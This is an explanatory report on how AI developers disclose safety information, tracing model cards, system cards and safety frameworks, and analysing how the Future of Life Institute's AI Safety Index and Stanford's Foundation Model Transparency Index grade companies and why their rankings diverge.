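# How AI developers' safety disclosures are rated, why they differ, and whether disclosure tracks safety

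## What do AI developers disclose about safety?

AI safety disclosure is the information that companies release about the dangers of their AI models: what a model can do, how the company tested it, which safeguards are in place and what has gone wrong in use. This report covers developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. The few that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. For years each developer decided for itself how much to publish. California and the European Union have since passed laws requiring some disclosure about the risks of frontier models, but much remains voluntary, and companies differ widely in how much they disclose. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that when a team from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored thirteen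 companies for transparency in 2025, IBM got 95 points out of 100 and xAI got 14.

### Three meanings of transparency

People use "transparency" for at least three activities, and a developer can do one well and the others poorly.

One kind of disclosure is safety research that other people can use. If a developer publishes a method for detecting deception in a model, for example, any other laboratory can apply it. But a reader may learn nothing from the paper about the model the developer is currently selling. In its 2018 Charter, quoted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety research would become more important.

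Documentation for a particular model describes its abilities, test results, known failures and intended uses. A developer can release a model without documenting it. Meta released Llama 4 with open weights, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters, but published no technical report on it. The Stanford team therefore distinguishes open models, whose weights are public, from transparent companies, which tell the public a significant amount about their practices.

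Developers can also explain the methods behind a safety claim. To check a claim that a model did too poorly on a biology test to count as dangerous, an outsider needs to know what the test involved, how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance (elicitation), and what score would have counted as dangerous. In November 2026 Anthropic reported an exercise in which teams of experts worked on research scenarios with its model Claude Mythos 5.2. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 stayed below the higher of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. In his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion but asked what higher number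 would have changed it, which Anthropic's extensive documentation did little to explain.

### The main types of document

Research papers are the most familiar form of disclosure, and their readers are mostly other researchers at universities and competing companies. A current example is Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers, which are filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index lists the classifiers among the industry's constructive attempts to deal with extreme risk, but its reviewers judged all of those attempts inadequate.

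Developers publish a system card (or model card) with a model to report its abilities, safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models. It has chapters on training data, OpenAI's internal use of the models, their biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, their capacity to speed up AI development, and safeguards, as well as a log of changes. Researchers, journalists, business customers and officials read such cards for different information.

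A card is hard to interpret without the developer's safety framework, the standing policy that states which dangerous abilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 applies that policy and places the model at level CB-1, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Policy analysts and regulators read frameworks closely, and a developer's own staff are supposed to act on them.

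In a risk report, a developer periodically assesses the overall danger from its models, taking its safeguards into account. These reports are mainly for readers who want to examine the whole argument, such as outside reviewers and governments. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) as "low" and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the assessment. Someone checking a single sentence in a card may therefore also need to read the framework and the risk report.

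Two further documents describe how a model should behave. A behaviour specification sets out the conduct and values the developer intends across many situations. A system prompt is narrower and contains the standing instructions a deployed model receives before the user types anything. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with publishing both. These documents are useful to users, companies that build products on a model, and researchers, because without a statement of what the developer intended, outsiders cannot tell a malfunction from a design decision.

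Developers publish incident reports after the fact. OpenAI, for instance, regularly describes malicious uses of its systems that it has disrupted. Governments, security specialists and other developers facing the same attackers can use these reports. The reports mostly describe other people's misconduct, however, and a developer risks less by publishing them than by describing its own failures.

### Who receives the information

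Besides publishing safety information, a developer can disclose different information to a regulator, an outside tester or a rival.

Developers publish only what they are willing to let everyone read, including competitors and attackers. They can share material with regulators in confidence. The Future of Life Institute looks at whether developers notify governments of serious incidents, and it has urged OpenAI to commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. A developer that reliably reported to the authorities in private might look secretive to someone reading its website.

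Outside testers need access to the model itself, which no document can replace. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He compared this estimate with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for autonomous AI. The comparison is inexact because METR's figure refers to a later internal model, but without METR's work he would have had only Anthropic's own account.

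Testing of this kind often stays private, and financial ties between evaluators and developers can create conflicts of interest. When Gray Swan (2026), a security company that carries out private evaluations for AI developers, launched a public tracker of model behaviour, it noted that much of the developers' internal test data is never published. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has published a conflict-of-interest policy. The Future of Life Institute now asks developers in its survey about their financial and governance ties to each outside evaluator.

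Developers have reasons to warn rivals about attacks and failures, but strong commercial reasons to tell them nothing about how they train their models. A developer can solve this problem by giving sensitive details to testers under a legal agreement, though everyone else then has to trust the testers.

### From the model card to the GPT-4 report

The system card grew out of a modest proposal. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, suggested that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Most of them worked at Google. Their worry was bias: researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had come to light only after companies put the systems into use. The proposed card had nine sections:

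- model details
- intended use
- factors (such as demographic groups or lighting conditions that might affect performance)
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Mitchell and colleagues mainly called on developers to break down test results by group, and by combinations such as age and race together, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people. They filled in two example cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments.

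*"Model Cards for Model Reporting"* (2019) let companies keep proprietary training techniques secret and give only a minimal description of their training data when they could not describe it in full. A model's card was also meant to help people affected by the model seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that this kind of documentation suits practitioners and regulators better than the people affected.

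In February 2019, a month after that conference, OpenAI took a more restrictive approach. It announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but withheld the full model, citing the danger of fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but not the dataset or training code. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. That month, the digital-rights group EFF objected to how OpenAI had handled it, arguing that hinting at dangers without backing them up is also risky.

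By May, the experiment was called staged release, in which a developer releases successively larger versions of a model over time and studies the effects of each before releasing the next. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gave OpenAI's account of how it went.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
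| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

During those nine months, four research institutions studied the model under legal agreements or through a secure interface. Cornell, for example, studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied use by extremists. OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, but said it could not observe skilled groups such as state agencies. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

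It is much less clear whether the delay prevented any harm. A group at Brown University had meanwhile built and published a similar model, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that obscurity was no longer a workable strategy once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions. Leaks can also undermine this approach. Stability AI tried something comparable with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after it opened hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). OpenAI did publish a detailed account of why it had withheld a model and what it learned from the wait.

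OpenAI withheld more in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It gave the model's scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks but said it would give no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, computing power, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety. It said it planned to share more with selected third parties. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the main reason was competition, and that safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable of harm.

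The same publication included OpenAI's long *GPT-4 System Card*, which described risks ranging from disinformation to weapons proliferation, as well as the evaluation and adversarial testing OpenAI had done since the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI therefore published a good deal about what GPT-4 might do wrong but almost nothing about how it had made the model.

Developers are also not entirely reliable about publishing model cards. In 2025 Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

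### The ratings, and the questions they raise

Several organisations now score developers on all this. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts grade nine companies on evidence the index collects. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores thirteen companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman assessed developers' work against catastrophic risks on two websites, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, which he last updated in September 2025. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, tests how models behave rather than assessing what their makers publish.

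The two indexes rank some developers very differently. OpenAI came second of nine companies in the AI Safety Index of July 2026, but second-to-last in the Transparency Index of December 2025 among the six companies that the Stanford team had scored every year. Meta came fourth in the Safety Index and last of those six in the Transparency Index. The dates and the sets of companies differ, but probably not by enough to explain such large gaps, so it matters what each rating counts. It also matters why one developer publishes what another withholds, since a low score could reflect commercial caution, fear of helping attackers or neglect.

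It is hard to tell whether developers that disclose more are also safer. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it cannot independently verify their claims, and that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor safety practice.

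## How does the AI Safety Index grade disclosure?

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024, the latest in July 2026. It describes the index as biannual, but on 2 December 2026 its home page still listed the July edition, Summer 2026, as current. The institute stopped collecting evidence for that edition on 3 June 2026, when developers' leading models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the grades in that edition do not reflect later models or incidents.

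### From evidence to grade

The institute first chooses which companies to grade. It looks for developers that rank highly on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and keep investing in frontier systems. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time of selection in April 2026, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its sustained research.

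Staff then collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. Most of it is public and comes from system cards, research papers, company policies, benchmark results and press reports. To fill gaps, the institute sent each company a survey of 35 questions, many of them about whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had not missed a survey since the first edition.

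The staff compile grading sheets that list what they found about each company under each indicator. The sheets also summarise the relevant law in the European Union, several American states and China, so that reviewers can tell which steps are voluntary and which the law requires. Seven outside experts read the sheets. They include the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the governance scholar Robert Trager of Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

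Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain and decides how much each indicator in that domain should count. Indicators are not scored individually. Written descriptions of the grades are meant to keep reviewers to a common standard. In the governance domain, for example, a B means defined roles and accountability measures with minor gaps, while an F means no credible accountability framework. Not every reviewer grades every domain, because the institute assigns domains by expertise.

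The institute converts the reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages them to get a company's score in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. All six domains count equally, however many indicators they contain.

### Where disclosure counts

One of the six domains is Information Sharing and Public Messaging, but disclosure also affects grades in most of the others.

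| Domain | Indicators | What developers' disclosure contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Results of dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation methods, outside reviews |
| Current Harms | 9 | Less than elsewhere: the domain uses outside benchmarks and reported incidents |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The framework itself |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Published safety research and strategy |
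| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing policies |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Model instructions, voluntary reports, incident reporting, public statements |

Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern technical documentation: whether a developer publishes its models' system prompts, and whether it publishes a behaviour specification.

Five concern voluntary cooperation. The institute checks whether the company has

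- submitted a report under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which publishes companies' answers to a common questionnaire
- signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI
- signed the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul
- answered the institute's own survey
- endorsed an open letter of October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it

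Two more indicators cover a company's promises and record on reporting serious incidents, especially to governments, and how openly its leaders talk about catastrophic risk. The last indicator covers the company's lobbying on safety regulation.

Only about half of these indicators measure whether a company has revealed facts about its own systems or practices. Three measure whether it has signed a code, pledge or letter, and two concern what it says in public debate. A company that openly opposes a safety bill can therefore lose marks for Information Sharing even if it has hidden nothing.

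Some of the most informative documents count mainly in other domains. Reviewers used the detail in system cards to grade Risk Assessment, where they placed Google DeepMind slightly behind its two main rivals because its model cards were less detailed. Safety research counts under Existential Safety, for which the institute drew on AI Lab Watch's record of papers and added newer work. The institute excludes technical papers, model cards and safety frameworks from the indicator on catastrophic risk because it assesses them elsewhere.

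Weighting the domains equally adds another distortion. Information Sharing has 27% of the indicators but counts for only a sixth of the overall score. If a reviewer gave every indicator in a domain the same weight, publishing a behaviour specification would count for one sixtieth of a company's total score, and publishing safety research for one twenty-fourth, or 2.5 times as much. Reviewers can weight indicators as they like, so the real ratio is unknown.

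### The Information Sharing grades

No company got an A for Information Sharing in July 2026. The December grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which did not cover Mistral.

| Company | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | System prompts public | Behaviour specification public | G7 report | Answered survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
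| OpenAI | B | B- | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D- | D+ | No | No | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | C- | D | No | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ | D | No | No | No | No |
| xAI | C | D | Some | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | C- | D- | No | No | No | No |
| Mistral | – | D- | No | No | No | No |

Anthropic came first because it is the only company that publishes both kinds of technical document and because reviewers thought its engagement with policy was generally positive. But it publishes system prompts only for its own website and apps, and the programmer Simon Willison found that these leave out the descriptions of the tools available to the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. The evidence sheet contrasts his warnings with the company's decision in February 2026 to give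 up some of its unilateral safety commitments.

OpenAI publishes a behaviour specification of about 28,000 words and regular reports on misuse of its products. But it said in the survey that it had no written requirement to notify outside bodies of serious incidents. Reviewers also criticised its lobbying, citing its opposition to California's safety law SB 53, its reversal within a month on Illinois legislation, and its connection to a political fund called Leading the Future.

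Google DeepMind got the same grade as OpenAI without publishing either technical document. It had signed the EU code and the Seoul commitments, reported to the G7 and answered the survey. It also says it aims to inform governments if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses a serious risk the company has not dealt with. Reviewers saw a gap between what its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, says about risk and how Google behaves politically, and called the company "largely uncooperative on policy".

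xAI makes an instructive comparison. It has released the text of several Grok system prompts, which Google has not done for Gemini, yet it scored five steps lower. It had filed no G7 report, signed only the safety chapter of the EU code and left the survey unanswered, and the institute found no commitment to report incidents to governments. Reviewers added that xAI is mostly silent on policy, apart from Elon Musk's personal support for an earlier California bill. For a company in the middle of the table, it seems, taking part in voluntary schemes can outweigh publishing technical material.

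Meta's grade rose by two steps. Reviewers cited a "weak disclosure record" and hostility to regulation, but also said the company took advanced AI's risks more seriously after a change of leadership. Meta had promised to publish a behaviour specification but had not yet done so. Mistral was the most dismissive of frontier risk. It had not published a safety framework, although it had agreed to do so by signing the Seoul commitments.

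The institute considers Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers. Z.ai's chief executive was also the only company leader to sign the superintelligence letter, but the company's grade was still no higher than a D. The only reason given in the domain's findings for the grades of Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek is that neither publishes system prompts or a behaviour specification. All three companies are based outside the G7, and for incident reporting the evidence sheet covers their duties under Chinese law but not what they have reported.

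### What the averages can bear

Between the last two editions, OpenAI's overall score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and its grade dropped from a C+ to a C. The cutoff between the two grades is 2.3, so a change of 0.03 on a scale of more than four points was enough to lower its grade. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 over the same period, but it kept its C.

A fall as small as OpenAI's could have several causes. The institute had added two indicators to Current Harms, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and Trager had joined the panel. OpenAI's grades fell in Risk Assessment, governance and Information Sharing, but rose in Current Harms and Existential Safety. If four reviewers graded each domain and one of them raised one grade by a typical step of 0.3, the domain score would rise by 0.075 and the overall score by 0.0125. Two such changes would have restored OpenAI's C+. The drop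 in grade is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI became less safe or less open.

Readers who try to reproduce the overall scores from the printed letters will also get the wrong answer. Anthropic's six letters are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which average as follows:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The institute reports 2.66, probably because it averages unrounded domain scores and rounds down when it prints a letter. For instance, if reviewers gave a B, a B- and a C+, the average would be 2.67, just short of the 2.7 needed for a B-, and the printed grade would be a C+. The overall grades fit this rule. Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 in December 2025 earned a D-, although it was much closer to a D (1.0), and xAI's 0.65 in July 2026 earned an F. Rounding down would also explain why all nine companies' reported scores are higher than the averages of their letter grades.

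| Company | Reported score | Average of six letters | Average without Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

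Leaving out Information Sharing lowers every company's average, so developers do relatively well in that domain. The ranking barely changes. Alibaba Cloud overtakes Z.ai in the last column, but it is already ahead when all six letters count, so the swap comes from using rounded letters rather than from dropping the domain. The institute's own scores put the two companies only 0.01 apart. If the institute does round down, using unrounded scores could not change the ranking in any other way. Even the highest scores their letters allow would not put xAI above Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai, or Google DeepMind above OpenAI.

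Removing the Information Sharing domain would not remove disclosure's influence on the index, because the other domains also assess published frameworks, evaluation reports, research and whistleblowing policies. Developers that do well on Information Sharing mostly do well on those too.

The Future of Life Institute's text and its table of grades also disagree in places. The results chapter gives OpenAI a C+ alongside its score of 2.28, while the table and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) give it a C. The text gives C- as the highest grade for Existential Safety, but the highest in the table is a D+. One passage refers to eight companies and then names nine. The index's web page describes a scale of whole letters, though the grades have pluses and minuses. None of these discrepancies changes a company's rank, but anyone quoting a grade should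 take it from the table and include the numerical score.

### Discretion, advocacy and missing evidence

Two reviewers can follow the same rules but give different grades because they weigh the facts differently. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this tension between expert discretion and consistency. To make grading more consistent, it supplies grade descriptions and kept most of the panel from the previous edition. But it does not publish individual grades, so readers cannot tell whether a C came from two reviewers who both gave a C or from one who gave a B and one who gave a D.

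Reviewers disagreed about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others pointed out that nobody had reported a case of retaliation against a whistleblower at these companies. The institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers, which would help readers judge whether a gap of 0.1 between two companies is meaningful.

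Another objection is that the institute is an advocacy group as well as a rater. Its home page carries the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and promotes campaigns next to the index. Some of the index's indicators reward agreement with a political position, most obviously the one on the superintelligence letter. The institute also gives companies credit for answering its own questionnaire. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the previous edition, Cumming (2025) called participation in the survey "a win for transparency". Answering can also help a company in other domains, where its answers serve as evidence. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used the survey to share details of their whistleblowing arrangements.

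The institute defends the index by saying that it leaves the grading to independent experts, chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and publishes the evidence they used. This only partly answers the criticism, because the institute still picks the indicators, the evidence and the experts. But the grades do not appear to reward political agreement. The only company whose leader signed the superintelligence letter got a D for Information Sharing, and top-ranked Anthropic was sharply criticised for its military work and weakened commitments.

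After coming last, Mistral objected on different grounds. It told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral and the three Chinese developers make models with open weights, and all four finished in the lower part of the table. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting an answer to its survey.

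Mistral's objection is fair for some of the indicators. One grades developers on whether they prevent others from disabling a model's safeguards through further training, which is much harder once anyone can download the model. Information Sharing also has no indicator that rewards releasing the weights. But a company that releases its weights can still publish a safety framework, answer a questionnaire or report incidents, and much of Mistral's low grade comes from omissions of this kind.

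The hardest problem is still that poor disclosure can look like poor practice. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F in Risk Assessment because they gave reviewers little or nothing to assess. The grade means that the public has no good evidence that these companies test adequately, though they may still do some testing.

To work around this, the institute uses the survey and investigative journalism to find practices that companies have not published, and it selects indicators on which the available evidence shows real differences. For instance, it does not grade how well developers protect their model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose what they spend on it. High grades also call for caution because they rest on unverified company reports. Outside Current Harms, the index therefore mostly grades what developers can document.

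### SaferAI's ratings and GovAI's rubric

For the Safety Frameworks domain the institute borrowed a structure from SaferAI, the nonprofit that ranks developers' published frameworks. SaferAI divides risk management into four parts, and these became the domain's four indicators:

- risk identification: how systematically the company looks for dangers
- risk analysis and evaluation: whether it turns the level of risk it will tolerate into measurable thresholds that trigger action
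- risk treatment: which safeguards it applies, and whether it keeps checking them
- risk governance: who is responsible, who oversees them, and what the company discloses

SaferAI also gave the institute the evidence behind its own assessments. The institute's reviewers read this material and assign their own grades, so SaferAI's scores are not part of the index. The reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and DeepSeek and Mistral each an F.

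The two ratings are not independent, because they share a set of questions and much of their evidence. If a framework ranks highly in both, two groups of readers have reached similar judgements about similar material. An omission in SaferAI's evidence could affect both ratings.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), offers a more detailed way to grade frameworks. It dates from before February 2025 and proposes seven criteria, made concrete by 21 indicators. Graders give each criterion its own letter, from A (gold standard) to F (substandard). The Future of Life Institute's reviewers give one letter for the whole framework, so a company with precise thresholds and weak oversight can get the same grade as one with vague thresholds and strong oversight. Separate grades would show which part needs work. However, the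 rubric covers only frameworks, so it could not replace the index's grades in the other five domains.

GovAI's proposal also offers three ways to apply the rubric. A survey would collect many people's grades. In a Delphi study, experts would grade separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds, which would reveal disagreements that the index's averages hide. In an audit, someone with access to internal records could check whether a company follows its framework, which a panel working from public documents and the company's own survey answers cannot do.

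## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index score developers?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a Stanford team's checklist of 100 questions about each company and its flagship foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that can serve as the base for many products. A company gets one point for each question it answers well enough in public. The score does not measure how dangerous the model is or how good the company's safety work is. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scored thirteen companies.

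That still seems to be the latest edition. Stanford CRFM presents it as current on its website, and Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news report from 13 October, covers it as the newest. Some citations give a later date because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same edition, appeared in a journal in 2026.

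### The 100 indicators

The indicators fall into three groups, which follow a model from its raw materials to its users.

| Group | Indicators | Subjects (number of indicators) | Average points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Training data (20), computing power and environmental impact (9), training methods and code (3), cost and organisation (2) | 9.2 |
| Model | 30 | Basic properties (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), mitigations (5), release (8) | 13.8 |
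| Downstream | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), monitoring after release (7), behaviour policy (4), safeguards for products built on the model (5), usage policy (5), accountability (3) | 17.8 |

Training data, computing power, usage and impact account for 41 of the 100 points. Risks and mitigations account for ten.

Each question is short and comes with notes on what counts as an answer and an example of a good one. One of the risk indicators reads "Are the risks considered when developing the model disclosed?" Another, on mitigations, reads "Does the developer evaluate and disclose the impact of post-training mitigations?" These are safeguards that a developer adds after the main training run. An indicator in the release group reads "Are risk thresholds disclosed?" Seven of the thirteen companies earned the thresholds point, which requires a company to say what level of risk it would find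 unacceptable, what level would trigger extra checks and what level is low enough for normal use.

Some criteria are demanding. To earn the point for a reproducible risk evaluation, a company must publish the code and prompts it used. Other criteria are lenient, because a company can sometimes earn a point by saying that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it, or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. For example, a developer earns the point on the indicator about workers who produce training data if it says it does not know their pay and conditions, even though readers still do not learn what the workers earn.

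### How the team awards points

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to file a report answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team considered six others too important to leave out, so it wrote their reports itself, using company websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same sources. Per company, on average, it found material the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed material they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant passages, so the researchers reviewed everything it found.

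Two members of the team then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company received its draft scores, whether or not it had filed a report, and had a week to send a first reply. On average, companies clarified or corrected their answers on 18.9 indicators and gained 9.7 points, while AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

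Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the thirteen final reports, so anyone can look up why a company lost a particular point, which the AI Safety Index does not allow. Such checks matter because the Stanford centre that houses the Transparency Index has partnerships with Google and with IBM, the top scorer. The team discloses these partnerships and says they did not affect the scores.

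Anthropic's results show how literally the scorers apply the criteria. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company earned the web-crawling point by naming its crawler, ClaudeBot, and explaining how websites can opt out. It got no point for describing its data processing, because its system card said it used several methods, "including deduplication and classification", and the scorers could not tell whether the list was complete. It also missed a point because it published protections for its data workers but not their pay.

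Anthropic did much better on risks, earning three of the five points. It listed the risks it had considered, published risk evaluations when it released the model, and named the outside parties it had hired to evaluate risk. It missed the point for reproducible risk evaluations, which only IBM earned, and the point for naming the outside bodies that had evaluated the model before deployment. Wan and colleagues do not list which developers earned that last point, but their totals imply that only IBM and Writer did.

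Anthropic scored four out of five points on mitigations. It listed its safeguards, matched them to risks, reported how well they worked and described how it protects the model's weights from theft. It missed the fifth point, which no company earned, because it didn't let outsiders reproduce its tests of those safeguards. OpenAI received the same score as Anthropic on each of the ten points.

### The 2025 scores

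The average score was 40.69. The table also adds up each company's points for risks and mitigations.

| Company | Total score | Risks and mitigations (out of 10) | Who wrote the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | 3 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | Company |
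| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | Index team |

One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only 46 and 31 are consistent with the published average.

IBM scored all 34 upstream points. Stanford HAI reports that IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for others to replicate it, and the only one to let outsiders such as auditors see the data. IBM also disclosed that its model cost $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer, which sells models to businesses, was the only other company to publish a cost.

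xAI, at the bottom of the index, earned most of its 14 points for routine documents. It earned four for information about the release, three for its behaviour policy, three for its usage policy, two for downstream safeguards, one for publishing capability tests and one for disclosing who provides its computing power. All thirteen companies earned the points for publishing terms of use and a change log, and for stating who may use the model and for what.

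Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, scoring 15% of the available points on average. They scored 25% for usage data, 26% for computing power and 29% for impact. Ten of the thirteen disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. Developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

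Twelve companies published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk evaluations when they released their models. None disclosed how much of its test material had appeared in the model's training data, although this overlap can inflate test results.

### Is the fall from 58 to 40 real?

The average score fell by 17 points between the 2024 and 2025 editions, but the two averages are not directly comparable because most of the indicators changed. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators as in 2023. The 2025 edition used 55 new indicators, 36 adapted from older ones and nine unchanged.

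Many of the new criteria are stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with an incomplete description of what its model can do, even one as vague as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. But a few criteria became easier to meet. For example, the team now asks for the five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

The set of companies scored also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and without them the 2025 average would have been 49. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged more than 60.

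The share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The team scored only companies that filed in 2024, but in 2025 it also scored six that had not. A company that files can reveal facts no outside search would find, such as how its staff are organised. The seven companies that filed in 2025 averaged 54 points, not far below the 2024 average, while the six that did not averaged 25. Some of that gap probably reflects a general reluctance to disclose, since the companies that did not file also did worse on six indicators that depend only on public material.

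Comparing only the nine companies that appear in both editions is fairer. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72. The other seven fell: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29, Mistral by 37 and AI21 Labs by fewer than 10. The average for the nine fell by five or six points, about a third of the drop in the overall average. This smaller drop still includes the effect of the new criteria.

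The best evidence of a real decline comes from facts that companies used to publish and then stopped publishing:

- AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text), as well as its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these.
- OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but no longer did so.
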